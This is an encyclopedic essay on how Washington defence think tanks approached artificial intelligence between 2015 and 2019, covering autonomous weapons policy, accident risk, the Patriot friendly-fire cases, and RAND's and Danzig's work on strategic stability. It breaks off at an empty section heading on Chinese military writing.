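# Washington national security think tanks and artificial intelligence, 2015 to 2019

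## How artificial intelligence reached Washington's defence think tanks

Between 2015 and early 2019, research institutes in Washington that advise the US government on defence began studying artificial intelligence (AI) as a subject in its own right. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), which former Pentagon officials founded in 2007, came to AI through the narrower question of weapons that pick their own targets. Two older and larger institutes, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) and the Brookings Institution, started AI programmes in 2018. The institutes' main concerns were accidents with autonomous weapons, the risk of war between major powers, and competition with China.

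A think tank is a research institute that writes for policymakers and relies on money from foundations, companies, governments or individuals. Brookings has relied on such donors since its founding in 1916, according to its *2019 Annual Report* (2019). A think tank has no authority over policy, so it tries to persuade the people who have it. It publishes reports with recommendations for officials and congressional staff, and holds events where officials meet outsiders. Brookings' *The Dawn of a New Era* (2018), a forum held on 12 June, featured a cybersecurity official from the Department of Homeland Security, a sitting congressman, and executives from Microsoft, IBM and Intel.

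Think tanks also give people somewhere to work between government posts. One speaker at the Brookings forum, James Baker, had been general counsel of the FBI for four years and was now a visiting fellow. Paul Scharre, the central figure at CNAS, had led the Pentagon working group that drafted the department's policy on autonomous weapons, then left to study such weapons from outside.

### Directive 3000.09 and the three kinds of weapon control

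Scharre's group drafted Directive 3000.09 (*DoDD 3000.09*), which the Defense Department issued on 21 November 2012. The directive requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but it does not ban autonomous weapons. Senior officials must approve most weapons that would select their own targets, once before development and again before fielding. The department exempted some classes from this requirement, chiefly defensive systems that shoot down incoming missiles. The policy did not change for a decade, and its one amendment in that time, in May 2017, only updated office titles and references.

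Few other governments had any such policy, and pressure for international rules was growing. Activists from 54 non-governmental organisations had formed the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. In May 2014 the states that belong to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers, held their first talks on autonomous weapons. The diplomats had no agreed definition of the thing they were discussing. CNAS began its Ethical Autonomy project in these circumstances, and its first paper, in February 2015, was mostly an attempt to fix the terms. Scharre and Horowitz (2015), in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, sorted weapons by what the person in charge decides:

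- A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that a person has chosen or approved (human "in the loop"). The German Wren torpedo of the Second World War ran straight for 400 metres and then homed in on propeller noise, but the submarine's crew had already picked the ship.
- A supervised autonomous weapon selects and engages targets itself while a person watches and can stop it (human "on the loop"). At least 30 countries had or were developing defensive systems of this sort by 2015, among them the American Aegis and Patriot, because missiles can arrive too fast for anyone to approve each shot.
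- A fully autonomous weapon selects and engages targets itself with no person able to step in (human "out of the loop"). The clearest example in service was the Israeli Harpy, which circles over a wide area and dives into any enemy radar that fits its criteria.

This scheme does not take into account how intelligent the machine is. Scharre and Horowitz compared the Harpy with the HARM, an American missile that also homes in on radars. The HARM covers its 90-kilometre range in about four and a half minutes, so a pilot who fires it without a particular radar in mind wastes it. The Harpy can stay airborne for at least 2.7 hours while it searches for a target. Although the two may carry similar sensors, the person launching a Harpy chooses only a type of target and an area, rather than a particular target as with the HARM.

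Some critics of the distinction argued that a homing missile also "selects" its target once its seeker switches on. Scharre and Horowitz answered that, by that standard, autonomous weapons would have existed for about seventy years and there would be nothing new to debate. This is a fair test of a definition, but it also suits militaries that already own thousands of homing missiles. Their categories closely follow the directive's, except that the Pentagon labels supervised weapons a subclass of autonomous ones.

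The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) replaced the 2012 version on 25 January 2023. Scharre (2023) called it the first major update of the policy. Breaking Defense reported that the directive grew from 15 pages to 24. The new version added ethical principles, a flowchart for deciding which weapons need senior review, and a working group to oversee the process. *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023), published by the department's own news service, described the core of the policy as unchanged. *Decoding the Defense Department's Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons* (Kahn, 2023) also found that the update clarified the policy more than it changed it.

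Campaigners saw the same continuity and disliked it. The Harvard Law School Human Rights Clinic warned that the directive could aid the development of autonomous weapons when it should control it. Human Rights Watch (2023) cited a 2019 Congressional Research Service finding that no weapon was known to have gone through the senior review. Either nobody had proposed a weapon that needed one, or the reviews were secret. When campaigners asked a Pentagon official in January 2023, the official would not discuss individual weapons. Outsiders therefore could not judge how strict the review was in practice.

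### The Third Offset, deep learning and China's plan

While diplomats argued over definitions, the Pentagon wanted more autonomous systems. In November 2014 the defence secretary, Chuck Hagel, announced an effort, later known as the Third Offset, to keep the American military lead through autonomy, AI and teams of people and machines. The first two offsets used better technology to make up for an opponent's greater numbers: nuclear weapons in the 1950s, then precision-guided weapons and the networks that direct them. Hagel's deputy, Robert Work, was the Third Offset's chief advocate.

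AI posed a difficulty that the earlier efforts had not. Most of the advances behind precision weapons came from government laboratories, but the AI boom was happening in private industry, Work told reporters at a March briefing (CNAS, *Transcript*, 2018). *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (Hoadley and Lucas, 2018), a Congressional Research Service study, put the Pentagon's unclassified AI investment in fiscal year 2016 at just over $600 million, compared with an estimated $20 billion to $30 billion by US technology companies. The Pentagon therefore had to work with companies that had no obligation to it, and an institute could help by bringing the two together.

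The AI boom began around 2010. Hoadley and Lucas attributed it to the combination of very large datasets, better machine learning methods and faster processors. Deep learning, which trains many-layered neural networks on such data, produced results that drew attention outside the field, including the 2016 victory of DeepMind's program AlphaGo over the Go champion Lee Sedol. By 2017 the US military had its own AI project, Project Maven, which used algorithms to help identify insurgent targets in Iraq and Syria.

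On 20 July 2017 the Chinese government released a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. Less than two months later Vladimir Putin said that whoever led in AI would rule the world, and Congress held hearings on military AI by the end of the year. CNAS announced its broad AI programme on 25 July, too soon after the Chinese plan to have been prompted by it. The earlier work on weapons explains the programme's origin better. The Chinese plan probably did more to enlarge the audience for such work.

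### What CNAS set up

The Ethical Autonomy project had covered only weapons, including the legal and moral questions they raised and their effect on relations between rival powers. Scharre ran it with Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania. In their first paper, they took no side on a treaty, except to say that a ban was premature while nobody agreed on what to ban. Scharre later wrote a book on the same subject, *Army of None* (2018).

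The Artificial Intelligence and Global Security Initiative was much wider. As Urwitz (2017), in *CNAS Launches Artificial Intelligence and Global Security Initiative*, announced, Scharre would lead it, with help from Gregory Allen, who had just finished a study of AI and national security for Harvard's Belfer Center. Its questions fall under five headings in CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security Initiative Research Agenda*. One from each gives the range:

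- Shifting power dynamics: which resources, such as large sets of training data, will gain or lose value as AI spreads?
- The character of conflict: how might AI affect the speed of war and people's control over it?
- Crisis stability, meaning how little reason rivals have to strike first or escalate in a crisis: could AI tempt states to strike first?
- AI safety: how likely is a "race to the bottom", in which countries cut corners on safety to field systems sooner?
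- Prospects for cooperation: which harms can one country avoid by acting alone, and which can countries avoid only together?

The fourth heading is unusual for a defence institute. Worries about controlling AI systems, and about competitors who skimp on safety, came from a small community of AI researchers and philosophers with few ties to the Pentagon. CNAS brought some of them in. Eric Schmidt, executive chairman of Google's parent company and chair of a Pentagon advisory board on innovation, gave the keynote at CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security Summit* on 1 November 2017. Dario Amodei, then a research scientist at OpenAI and later the head of Anthropic, also spoke, on AI safety, and his OpenAI colleague Jack Clark spoke on policy.

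Three months later, in February 2018, several of the same people published a joint report, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*. Its 26 authors included Scharre, Allen, Amodei and Clark. CNAS produced it with OpenAI and two university institutes that study catastrophic risks, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, among others. The report covers how attackers might use AI against computer systems, in the physical world (with drones, for example) and in politics, through surveillance and disinformation. CNAS recorded that when Work recommended it to reporters the next month as a CNAS report, Scharre stepped in to credit the many other institutions involved.

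CNAS launched a Task Force on Artificial Intelligence and National Security on 15 March 2018. Work, who had left government and was now at CNAS, co-chaired it with Andrew Moore, dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University. Scharre was executive director and Horowitz was research director. CNAS (2018) listed 14 other members, who came from universities, companies such as Cisco and the arms maker BAE Systems, and AI organisations including OpenAI and the Partnership on AI.

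Scharre gave the task force five aims. The United States should remain a world leader in AI research, and its government should have the contracts and staff to use what American companies build. The country should prepare for malicious uses of AI by others, such as Russian bots on Twitter and the Islamic State's home-made armed drones. Its own uses of AI for security should be safe and lawful. It should also stay competitive through any economic upheaval that AI might cause.

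The focus shifted from how AI would change relations among states in general, the subject of the previous July's research agenda, to what one state should do to stay ahead and to behave well while doing so. Safety remained among the aims. Two of the agenda's five headings, crisis stability and cooperation with other powers, have no counterpart there, although the task force was formally part of the Initiative and CNAS researchers continued to write about both subjects. Work went further in the same direction, likening AI to the Space Race and asking whether the country needed a national AI agency.

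Robert Work expected the task force to take 18 months, but it lasted until 2023, according to the dates in CNAS's *Task Force on Artificial Intelligence and National Security*.

### CSIS, Brookings and others

CNA, a research centre near Washington that works for the Navy, also took up artificial intelligence early. It published a long study by Andrew Ilachinski, *AI, Robots, and Swarms*, in January 2017, six months before the CNAS Initiative began. The larger general-purpose institutes took up the subject about a year after that.

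Two CSIS departments worked on AI. The Technology Policy Program launched *A National Machine Intelligence Strategy for the United States* on 1 March 2018, in work led by William A. Carter. The strategy covered the whole economy as well as defence. A separate group that studies the defence industry held roundtables on military spending on AI, obstacles to adopting it and how other countries were handling it. According to CSIS's *Understanding Artificial Intelligence*, the group planned to release its full report on 5 November 2018. *Artificial Intelligence and National Security*, by Hunter, Sheppard and colleagues, concentrated on the skilled staff, data and testing that AI needs before it is useful to a military.

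At Brookings, the push to study AI came from its president, John Allen, a retired Marine general who took the post in 2017 and made AI and emerging technology one of three research priorities in 2018. That April he and Darrell West, who ran the governance programme, published a general survey, *How artificial intelligence is transforming the world* (West and Allen 2018). In September Brookings launched *A Blueprint for the Future of AI* (2018), a series in which its scholars wrote about AI in their own fields, including school placement, access to credit and national security.

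Defence made up a smaller share of the AI work at Brookings than at CNAS. When Brookings combined its AI work in an Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technology Initiative, the first two strands were governance and bias. In 2019 a strand on national security under Chris Meserole was still only planned, but Ryan Hass, a China specialist at Brookings, was already leading a dialogue between Americans and Chinese on the risks of AI in security.

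| Body | Programme | Date | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | Ethical Autonomy project | First paper February 2015 | Paul Scharre, Michael Horowitz |
| CNAS | AI and Global Security Initiative | 25 July 2017 | Paul Scharre |
| CSIS | National machine intelligence strategy | 1 March 2018 | William A. Carter |
| CNAS | Task Force on AI and National Security | 15 March 2018 | Robert Work, Andrew Moore |
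| Brookings | A Blueprint for the Future of AI | September 2018 | Scholars from several programmes |
| CSIS | Study of AI and national security | Report planned for 5 November 2018 | Andrew Hunter, Lindsey Sheppard |
| Brookings | AI and Emerging Technology Initiative | 2019 | Darrell West, Nicol Turner Lee, Chris Meserole |

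## Autonomous weapons and accidents: the argument CNAS made

The first CNAS paper on autonomous weapons defined them but did not say how dangerous they were. A year later, Scharre (2016) examined the danger in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*. He set aside the legal and moral questions that filled most of the public debate, and assumed that an autonomous weapon would work lawfully and as intended most of the time. He argued that its failures could still do far more harm than those of a similar weapon whose targets a person approves, because people might not be able to stop them in time.

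### Damage potential

Scharre defined risk as the probability that a system will fail, together with the consequences if it does. Failure included any behaviour the operator did not intend, whether caused by a bug, a broken part, a hacker or an unforeseen situation. He focused mostly on the consequences, which he called "damage potential", meaning the harm a failing system could do before a person could correct it.

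Damage potential depends on the hazard of the task, so a faulty car is more dangerous than a faulty toaster. It also grows with the time between failure and correction. An operator can halt a semi-autonomous system after one mistake, but a supervised autonomous system keeps going until someone notices the fault, works out what is wrong and steps in. Scharre gave the example of a self-driving car with a steering wheel. An attentive driver might stop a slow car, but the wheel gives an inattentive driver in dense highway traffic "merely the illusion of control". A weapon's damage potential also rises with its speed of attack, how much ammunition it carries and how far it can travel.

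To show how these factors combine, Scharre compared four weapons that attack radars: the HARM missile, the Harpy, and two hypothetical drones.

| Weapon | Who picks each target | Time to search | Wrong targets it could hit before a person can step in |
|---|---|---|---|
| HARM missile | A person, before launch | About 4.5 minutes | One |
| Harpy | The weapon | Over 2.5 hours | One |
| Drone with human approval | A person, before each strike | Hours | One, after which the operator can refuse further strikes |
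| Drone without human approval | The drone | 8 to 24 hours | As many as its ammunition allows |

Suppose all four have the same sensor and the same faulty software, which mistakes friendly or civilian objects for enemy radars. The HARM will do harm only if one of these objects is within its narrow field of view during its short flight. The Harpy searches for longer, so it is more likely to find one, and an operator who discovers the fault may be unable to recall the Harpies already in the air. The operator of the drone that needs approval has a chance to stop after the first error. The drone that needs no approval could keep attacking until it ran out of missiles. Because it can return to base, a military might also send it on patrol before any fighting began, and its software could then in effect start a war.

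Autonomy accounts for only part of these differences. Nobody approves the Harpy's target, but a single Harpy can destroy only one wrong target. The potential damage is much greater when a weapon that needs no approval also carries many missiles. Scharre claimed only that an autonomous weapon has more damage potential than an otherwise equivalent weapon with a person in the loop.

He then considered a whole fleet instead of a single weapon. A thousand copies of one program will make the same mistake in the same situation, whereas people tend to make different ones. Even if each weapon failed less often than a human operator would, all of them might fail together and attack their own side. And even a weapon with only a 1 in 10,000 chance of hitting friendly forces at each encounter would hit them about a hundred times in a million encounters.

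### Normal accidents and the Patriot shootdowns

Better testing can make failures rarer, but Scharre argued that it cannot eliminate them. He took his reasons from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who held that accidents are "normal", meaning rare but bound to happen eventually, in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. The parts of a complex system affect one another in ways that designers cannot list in advance, and tight coupling means that one failure sets off the next before anyone can react.

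The standard example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, where several small faults combined in a way nobody had planned for. Moisture from a leaky seal shut off two cooling pumps. Workers had left a valve in the emergency cooling system closed, and a repair tag hid the light that would have warned the operators. A second valve then opened to release pressure and stuck open, and its indicator light failed. All this took 13 seconds, but the operators needed two hours and 20 minutes to find the stuck valve.

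Scharre's military example was the Patriot, an American system that shoots down aircraft and ballistic missiles. In semi-automatic mode, a Patriot battery fires only when an operator authorises the shot, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft.

On 24 March a battery's software classified a British Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars. The electronic signal that should have identified the Tornado as friendly did not work, a problem already known from training exercises. This battery was in semi-automatic mode, so a person had to approve the shot. The operator trusted the computer and approved it, and the Tornado's two crew members died.

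John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who had studied the Patriot on and off for more than 35 years, described what happened next in *Patriot Wars* (2017). After the Tornado was lost, commanders kept the launchers on standby so that someone could take a second look before a battery fired. On 2 April radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The officer directing the batteries ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the order allowed them to fire, and the first available launcher did. With no ballistic missile to hit, the interceptor's seeker probably found a nearby US Navy F/A-18, whose pilot was killed.

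Two of the Patriots' 11 engagements in the invasion, or 18 percent, ended with the loss of a friendly aircraft. Coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties, so there was about one shootdown for every 20,000 flights. Scharre used both figures. With 60 batteries in the field and possibly millions of chances for a Patriot to observe a friendly aircraft, even a very unlikely error was likely to kill someone.

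The case fits his argument less neatly than he suggested. He wrote that "Humans were in the loop for both engagements", but by his own account the second battery was in an auto-fire mode. Under his definitions, that made it a supervised autonomous weapon, with a person on the loop. The two accidents therefore involved different problems. The Tornado's loss showed that a person's approval adds little safety if that person simply trusts the machine. The F/A-18 was lost because a supervisor did not know, or had forgotten, what the machine would do next.

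Neither accident refutes Scharre, who claimed only that people limit failures. He argued that the losses stopped at two because people could take back control. A Patriot that nobody could switch off might have gone on shooting at friendly aircraft. This is plausible, but it was commanders who ended the losses, not the operators at the consoles. The commanders' first correction, the standby order, helped to set up the second accident. After the second accident, the Air Force forbade Patriot units to fire without its permission. Hawley noted that this more or less took the Patriot out of the war, since ballistic missiles arrive too quickly for anyone to ask. Luckily, no more missiles came. The safeguard that worked was the commanders' ability to shut the system down, which they also have with a supervised autonomous weapon, provided they can still reach it.

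Hawley was more pessimistic than Scharre about human operators. The Patriot's designers had adapted its automatic mode from Safeguard, a system built to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space, but the Patriot had to operate where many friendly aircraft were flying. Hawley warned the Army about this in 1992, but after the Patriot's apparent success in the Gulf War, the Army came to trust the automatic mode more while cutting the training and experience of its crews. He wrote that people are bad at watching a machine for hours and then taking over within a minute, and that a poorly trained crew makes a system "de facto fully automated".

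He also found that rote drills had left operators as brittle as the software, able to handle only the situations they had practised. This weakens Scharre's contrast between varied people and identical machines, because crews who learn the same drills and trust the same display can make the same mistake.

Some organisations do run dangerous systems with very few accidents. The US Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat between 1915 and 1963. It then introduced a strict safety programme called SUBSAFE, and by 2003 it had lost no submarine certified under the programme. Scharre doubted that many branches of many countries' armed forces could keep up such standards for all their autonomous weapons. Hawley judged that the Patriot units had not met them before the war or since.

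### Jeffrey Ding's rival explanation

One weakness of normal accident theory is that no period of safe operation can disprove its claim that an accident will come eventually. The theory can also make a fault look inevitable when somebody could have fixed it. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, made the second criticism in *Machine Failing* (2024), which traced military accidents to the way armed forces buy software, often decades before anyone is hurt.

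The Pentagon has traditionally used a waterfall model to develop systems. Officials write the requirements, a contractor designs and builds the system, and the soldiers who will use it can try it properly only near the end. Ding argued that this causes accidents in three ways. Contractors produce confusing controls because no user has complained in time. They miss dangers that a user would have spotted. When tests do reveal a fault, redesigning the system costs too much, so the military fields it anyway.

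The loss of the Tornado fits this account well. Operational tests had shown that a Patriot could mistake an aircraft for a radar-homing missile, but nobody corrected the fault or taught crews about it. Ding also counted a third friendly-fire incident, in which an American F-16 pilot destroyed a Patriot radar that had locked on to the aircraft, bringing the total to three incidents in 12 engagements, or 25 percent. He conceded that the F/A-18 case fits normal accident theory better, because the false track came from an interaction between radars that would have been hard to discover in development.

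Ding found the same pattern at sea. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board, after crew members reported that the climbing plane was descending. Years earlier an engineer had pushed for the ship's Aegis system to display how fast an aircraft was climbing or descending. The displays lacked this, so the crew had to work it out during combat. In 2017 ten sailors died when the destroyer *John S. McCain* hit a tanker, partly because of touch-screen steering controls that crews disliked. Ding contrasted these cases with the 2021 evacuation of Kabul, when an Air Force software team used comments from users to repair an overloaded flight-planning tool within 12 hours.

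The contrast is suggestive but weak evidence. The Kabul software fired no weapons, and Ding followed it through a single 17-day operation. He did not compare his three accidents with systems that contractors built the same way but that caused no accidents, so his cases cannot show how much the waterfall model adds to the risk. The two explanations are also compatible. Hawley called the Patriot shootdowns normal accidents but also blamed the waterfall model, and Ding accepted that bad procurement can leave a military with a complex, tightly coupled system.

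Scharre and Ding differ most in their recommendations. If Ding is right, militaries that involve operators from the start could prevent many of the accidents that Scharre treated as an unavoidable result of complexity. That would lower the probability of failure, but damage potential would still matter because, as Ding acknowledged, even users who take part from the beginning cannot foresee every situation.

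### People and machines together

Scharre's remedy was to automate most of the work but keep a person in the loop. He distinguished three jobs a person can do when using a weapon: operating it, judging whether an attack is right, and acting as a fail-safe by stopping it when something goes wrong. In 1999 an American crew over Serbia did all three at once. They were steering a bomb by its camera towards a suspected radar when, seconds before impact, they saw what looked like a church steeple and diverted the bomb to an empty field.

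Scharre argued that machines could take over the steering while people kept the other two jobs. The Army's C-RAM, a gun that protects bases from rockets and mortars, already worked this way. Its computers track the incoming round, aim the gun and mark off zones around friendly aircraft. A person checks that the target is real and the sky is clear before pressing the button. That pause also loosens the coupling, since one error no longer leads straight to the next.

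Scharre supported this with an example from chess. Garry Kasparov, the world champion, lost to IBM's computer Deep Blue in 1997 and a year later promoted a form of the game in which people and computers play as a team. Scharre wrote that such teams played better than either people or machines alone. In a footnote, however, he admitted that when a player had only 30 to 60 seconds, the person already added nothing and might introduce errors. He expected this time limit to rise as computers improved, until people added nothing however long they had.

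By his own forecast, the advantage of chess teams was temporary, so chess gives no lasting reason to keep people in the loop. The church in Serbia gives a better reason. Chess has fixed rules and both players can see the whole board, whereas the crew noticed that the situation was not the one their orders described. A person can be worth having to notice such things even if the machine aims better and faster. But Hawley found that people who mostly watch are bad at noticing that something has gone wrong and acting on it in time.

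### From flash crash to flash war

Scharre then asked what happens when two sides' automated systems react to each other, using the stock market as his model. On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones index lost nearly 10 percent of its value within minutes. US regulators concluded that a program had carried out in 20 minutes a very large sale that would normally have taken hours, and that high-speed trading programs had reacted to the sale and to one another. The cause remains in dispute. In 2015 the Justice Department charged a trader in London with manipulating the market, and independent researchers pointed to a combination of causes.

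Scharre drew a parallel with war. In both settings, rivals do not show each other their algorithms, so neither can test how the two sets will interact. If one side's behaviour is predictable, the other can exploit it. The algorithms also act faster than people can follow. Stock exchanges use circuit breakers to halt trading when a price moves too quickly, and more than 1,000 of them tripped on one day in August 2015. War has no authority that could impose such a halt. Two automated forces might therefore escalate a small incident into what Scharre called a "flash war" before either government had decided to fight.

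He later narrowed the idea. In a 2018 Carnegie Council talk, *Army of None*, he said that a physical flash war was "probably not that plausible". Ships and aircraft take time to move, so people could at least begin to react. Computer attacks worried him more because they can interact within milliseconds. That September, writing for a wider audience in Foreign Policy's *A Million Mistakes a Second*, he warned that a flash war would be "downright disastrous" but did not say, at least in his opening, how likely one was. The stock market comparison is strongest for computer networks, where software acts on software, as it does in automated trading. It is weaker for drones and missiles, although even a slow exchange of fire between machines could be dangerous in a crisis between nuclear powers.

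### *Army of None* and the dispute over a ban

Scharre's book *Army of None*, published in spring 2018, brought these arguments to general readers. It added interviews with officials, engineers and campaigners, a history of attempts to ban weapons, and the moral questions that the 2016 report had left out. Its best-known passage comes from his time as an Army Ranger in Afghanistan. A girl of five or six walked around his team's position with some goats, reporting it to the Taliban by radio. Under the laws of war she was taking part in the fighting, so the soldiers could lawfully have shot her, but none of them suggested it. Scharre argued that a machine built to follow the law would have killed her.

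Scharre also asked why so few militaries used autonomous weapons when the technology was decades old. In the 1980s the US Navy had a version of the Tomahawk missile that could search for Soviet ships by itself, but retired it in the 1990s. Officers told him that a captain who did not know where the enemy was had little reason to use an expensive missile to find out. A drone that finds nothing can come home, so this restraint may not last. Klare (2018) reported in *Army of None*, his review for the Arms Control Association, that Scharre thought the main reason to build fully autonomous weapons was the fear that others would, which could become a "self-fulfilling prophecy".

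Scharre is cautious about a ban in *Army of None*. Lewis, in a review of the same title, noted that Scharre kept his own view for the conclusion, where he called on states to agree which uses of autonomy are acceptable and which "go too far". In his Carnegie Council talk, Scharre set out a case for banning machines that target people, since software may never recognise a genuine surrender, but said he was not adopting it. He had been more sceptical about usefulness in his 2016 report, which called the military value of such weapons "questionable, at best".

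Reviewers mostly praised Scharre's book. Defense.info's review, *Army of None* (2018), judged him sympathetic to the Pentagon but fair to those who wanted a ban. Carvin (2018), in *War Machines*, complained that he relied too much on films such as *The Terminator* and neglected allies who might be unable to keep up with American technology. She also pointed out that nobody had defined "meaningful human control", which a ban was supposed to protect.

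The campaigners had prominent scientists on their side. An open letter of July 2015 called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control. More than 2,700 AI and robotics researchers had signed it by the time one of its organisers defended it in *We should not dismiss the dangers of killer robots so quickly* (The Conversation). In 2017 supporters of a ban released *Slaughterbots*, a short film in which terrorists get hold of tiny drones that fly at people's heads and explode. Scharre called it "very much science fiction" in IEEE Spectrum (2017). Four of the campaigners, among them the AI researcher Stuart Russell, replied point by point. Scharre answered in *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons* (IEEE Spectrum, 2018) that people who agreed on what was technically possible could still disagree about how governments and societies would react.

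Scientific American's *Don't Let Robots Pull the Trigger* warned that near-term technology could give small states and terrorists a new weapon that needed little money or skill. Scharre's accident argument does not depend on such misuse. It gives even a military with no interest in a treaty reasons to hold back on autonomous weapons, for the sake of its own troops.

The two sides also disagreed about whether autonomous weapons already existed. In 2016 Scharre wrote that they "generally do not exist", although he classed the Harpy as fully autonomous in the same report. By his later account, Turkey, China, India and South Korea had acquired the Harpy, and China had reportedly copied it. Calling such weapons rare would have been more accurate. In 2022 Russell wrote in *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, that weapons able to attack people and objects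 without further human intervention were already in use in some conflicts.

Governments moved more slowly. Freedberg (2019), in *Should We Ban 'Killer Robots'?*, counted 26 that supported a ban in March 2019. The United States, Russia and the United Kingdom were not among them. China was, but it wanted to ban only the use of such weapons, not their development or production.

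## Strategic stability and competition with China

Scharre's argument about accidents concerned weapons that fail, but AI could also make war more likely while working as intended, or merely by frightening a rival. The RAND Corporation, a California institute that has advised the US military since the 1940s, studied this danger in nuclear forces, where a mistake would do the most harm. Geist and Lohn (2018), in *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War*, looked ahead to 2040 and asked how AI would affect strategic stability, the condition in which rival powers have little reason to strike first or escalate in a crisis.

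### RAND's workshops on nuclear war

RAND held three workshops in May and June 2017. Sixteen people, many of them RAND staff, met in Santa Monica to work through four imagined crises. In one, Pakistan had used small nuclear weapons to turn back an Indian invasion. The group had to identify which uses of AI would tempt nuclear states. In San Francisco, 19 people, including prominent AI researchers and weapons experts from the national laboratories, debated two such uses: finding an enemy's missiles and advising leaders in a crisis. In Arlington, 15 people, some from the Pentagon and the State Department, then discussed what governments could do.

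Nuclear deterrence depends on each side being able to hit back after an attack. Accurate missiles can destroy silos, so nuclear powers also put warheads on submarines and on launchers that move by road or rail. AI could help an enemy find those launchers by combining images and other sensor data. A state that feared losing its missiles would have reason to fire them early in a crisis or to build more, even if its rival never meant to attack.

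A mobile launcher can drive away while a weapon is in flight, so an attacker that finds it may still fail to destroy it. Geist and Lohn used an unpublished RAND model to estimate that, with a flight time of ten minutes, an attacker would need three 475-kiloton warheads to cover a single launcher. One or two nuclear cruise missiles would be enough if fired from nearby, and even conventional weapons might work from a few minutes away. An attacker would therefore have to move forces near the launchers, which would alarm the other side. Geist and Lohn saw some hope in this, since rivals could agree to keep such weapons a certain distance away. Inspectors can check where missiles are more easily than they can check what software does.

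Geist and Lohn argued that a tracking system could do harm even if it did not work, as long as the other side believed it might. They saw a sign of such fears in Status-6, a Russian nuclear-powered underwater drone designed to cross an ocean by itself and destroy a stretch of the American coast. Russia probably meant it as a last means of retaliation, but Western observers saw a doomsday weapon. In a later set of essays, *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Herbert Lin, Michael Horowitz and Cameron Tracy examined how hype about new technology affects leaders' decisions before and during crises.

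The second use, an AI adviser, would have no direct connection to the missiles. Geist and Lohn thought it reasonable to expect that by 2040 a machine could play parts of a military war game better than people. Leaders might then trust its advice as much as a human adviser's, although nobody could have trained it on a real nuclear exchange. The participants split into three camps over both uses:

| Camp | Finding mobile launchers | Advising leaders |
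|---|---|---|
| Complacents | Decoys and poor data will defeat AI even in 2040 | The task needs a machine as capable as people in general, which is unlikely |
| Alarmists | Even a suspected ability could push a rival to strike first | No algorithm should have any part in nuclear decisions |
| Subversionists | The side being tracked can trick the AI, which may restore its confidence | An enemy could hack the adviser, corrupt its training data or feed it misleading signals |

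Participants did not divide neatly by profession. In San Francisco, a group of mostly nuclear experts concluded that AI could track launchers, while a group that included a leading expert on fooling neural networks disagreed. Geist and Lohn acknowledged that their AI participants probably cared more about safety than most of their colleagues did, so the Complacents may have been underrepresented. The workshops show the range of expert opinion in 2017, but they can't be used to estimate how likely any of these outcomes is.

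AI might also make deterrence more stable. In 1983 the Soviet early-warning system reported an American attack that was not happening, and more reliable software could prevent such false alarms. Better intelligence would make it harder to prepare an attack in secret. A government might even share its advisory algorithm with its enemy, so that both knew what would provoke retaliation, though the enemy could then do anything just short of that. Most of these benefits require both sides to have similar technology. The participants expected the danger to be greatest just after a new AI capability appeared, before anyone understood its faults.

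They were sceptical about controlling AI by treaty. Several AI researchers suggested limiting the supply of graphics processors, since only a few factories made them, but many others doubted this would work. Washington began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, but to stay ahead rather than as part of an agreement with China.

### Danzig's *Technology Roulette*

Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the Navy, thought the problem went well beyond nuclear weapons. In CNAS's *Technology Roulette* (2018), he accepted that the US military should seek better technology than any opponent but denied that superiority would make the country secure. Superior weapons can deter an enemy from choosing to attack, but they cannot deter accidents, because nobody chooses them.

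Danzig went further, arguing that superiority adds to the risk. Rivals usually copy a new technology soon, and many of them will spend less on safety than the United States does. Each American advance therefore leads to more complex systems, with more ways to affect one another. He expected accidents, sabotage and "emergent effects", meaning unintended behaviour that arises when systems interact, and wrote that the American security establishment sometimes "will lose control of what it creates".

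Scharre's main remedy had been to keep a person in the loop. Danzig considered this "of little and declining benefit". He explained in a Breaking Defense interview, *Why A 'Human In The Loop' Can't Control AI* (2018), that commanders now see a battle mostly through computers. If North Korea carried out a cyberattack on the American power grid and software blamed Russia, a person would still decide whether to retaliate, but would be considering the wrong country.

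Danzig first recommended that the military put some of the effort it spends preparing for enemies into preparing for its own mistakes. He also recommended that it design systems so that failures do less damage, before it comes to depend on them. For example, Stuxnet, the computer worm that sabotaged Iran's nuclear programme, had a built-in shutdown date. Danzig also reproduced a checklist that Jason Matheny, head of the intelligence agencies' research arm, used before starting a programme. Matheny used it to consider how soon a major rival could turn the technology into a weapon, how foreign intelligence might misread the programme, and whether the United States would regret the work if someone stole it.

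The most demanding remedy was cooperation with opponents, through accident reporting, shared controls, joint emergency plans and treaties. Danzig pointed to nuclear arms control, which was slow and imperfect but helped limit the number of nuclear powers to nine, when many experts had predicted dozens. RAND's participants had agreed that AI was too different from nuclear technology for the same kind of treaty to work. Their objection applies less to Danzig's smaller proposals, since two governments can warn each other about an accident without inspecting each other's software.

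Danzig saw no way to eliminate the risk or even stop it from growing, and he thought nobody could estimate it reliably. His argument gives the Pentagon good reason to prepare for accidents, but without a reliable estimate, the Pentagon cannot judge how much superiority would be worth giving up to avoid them.

### What Chinese military writing showed

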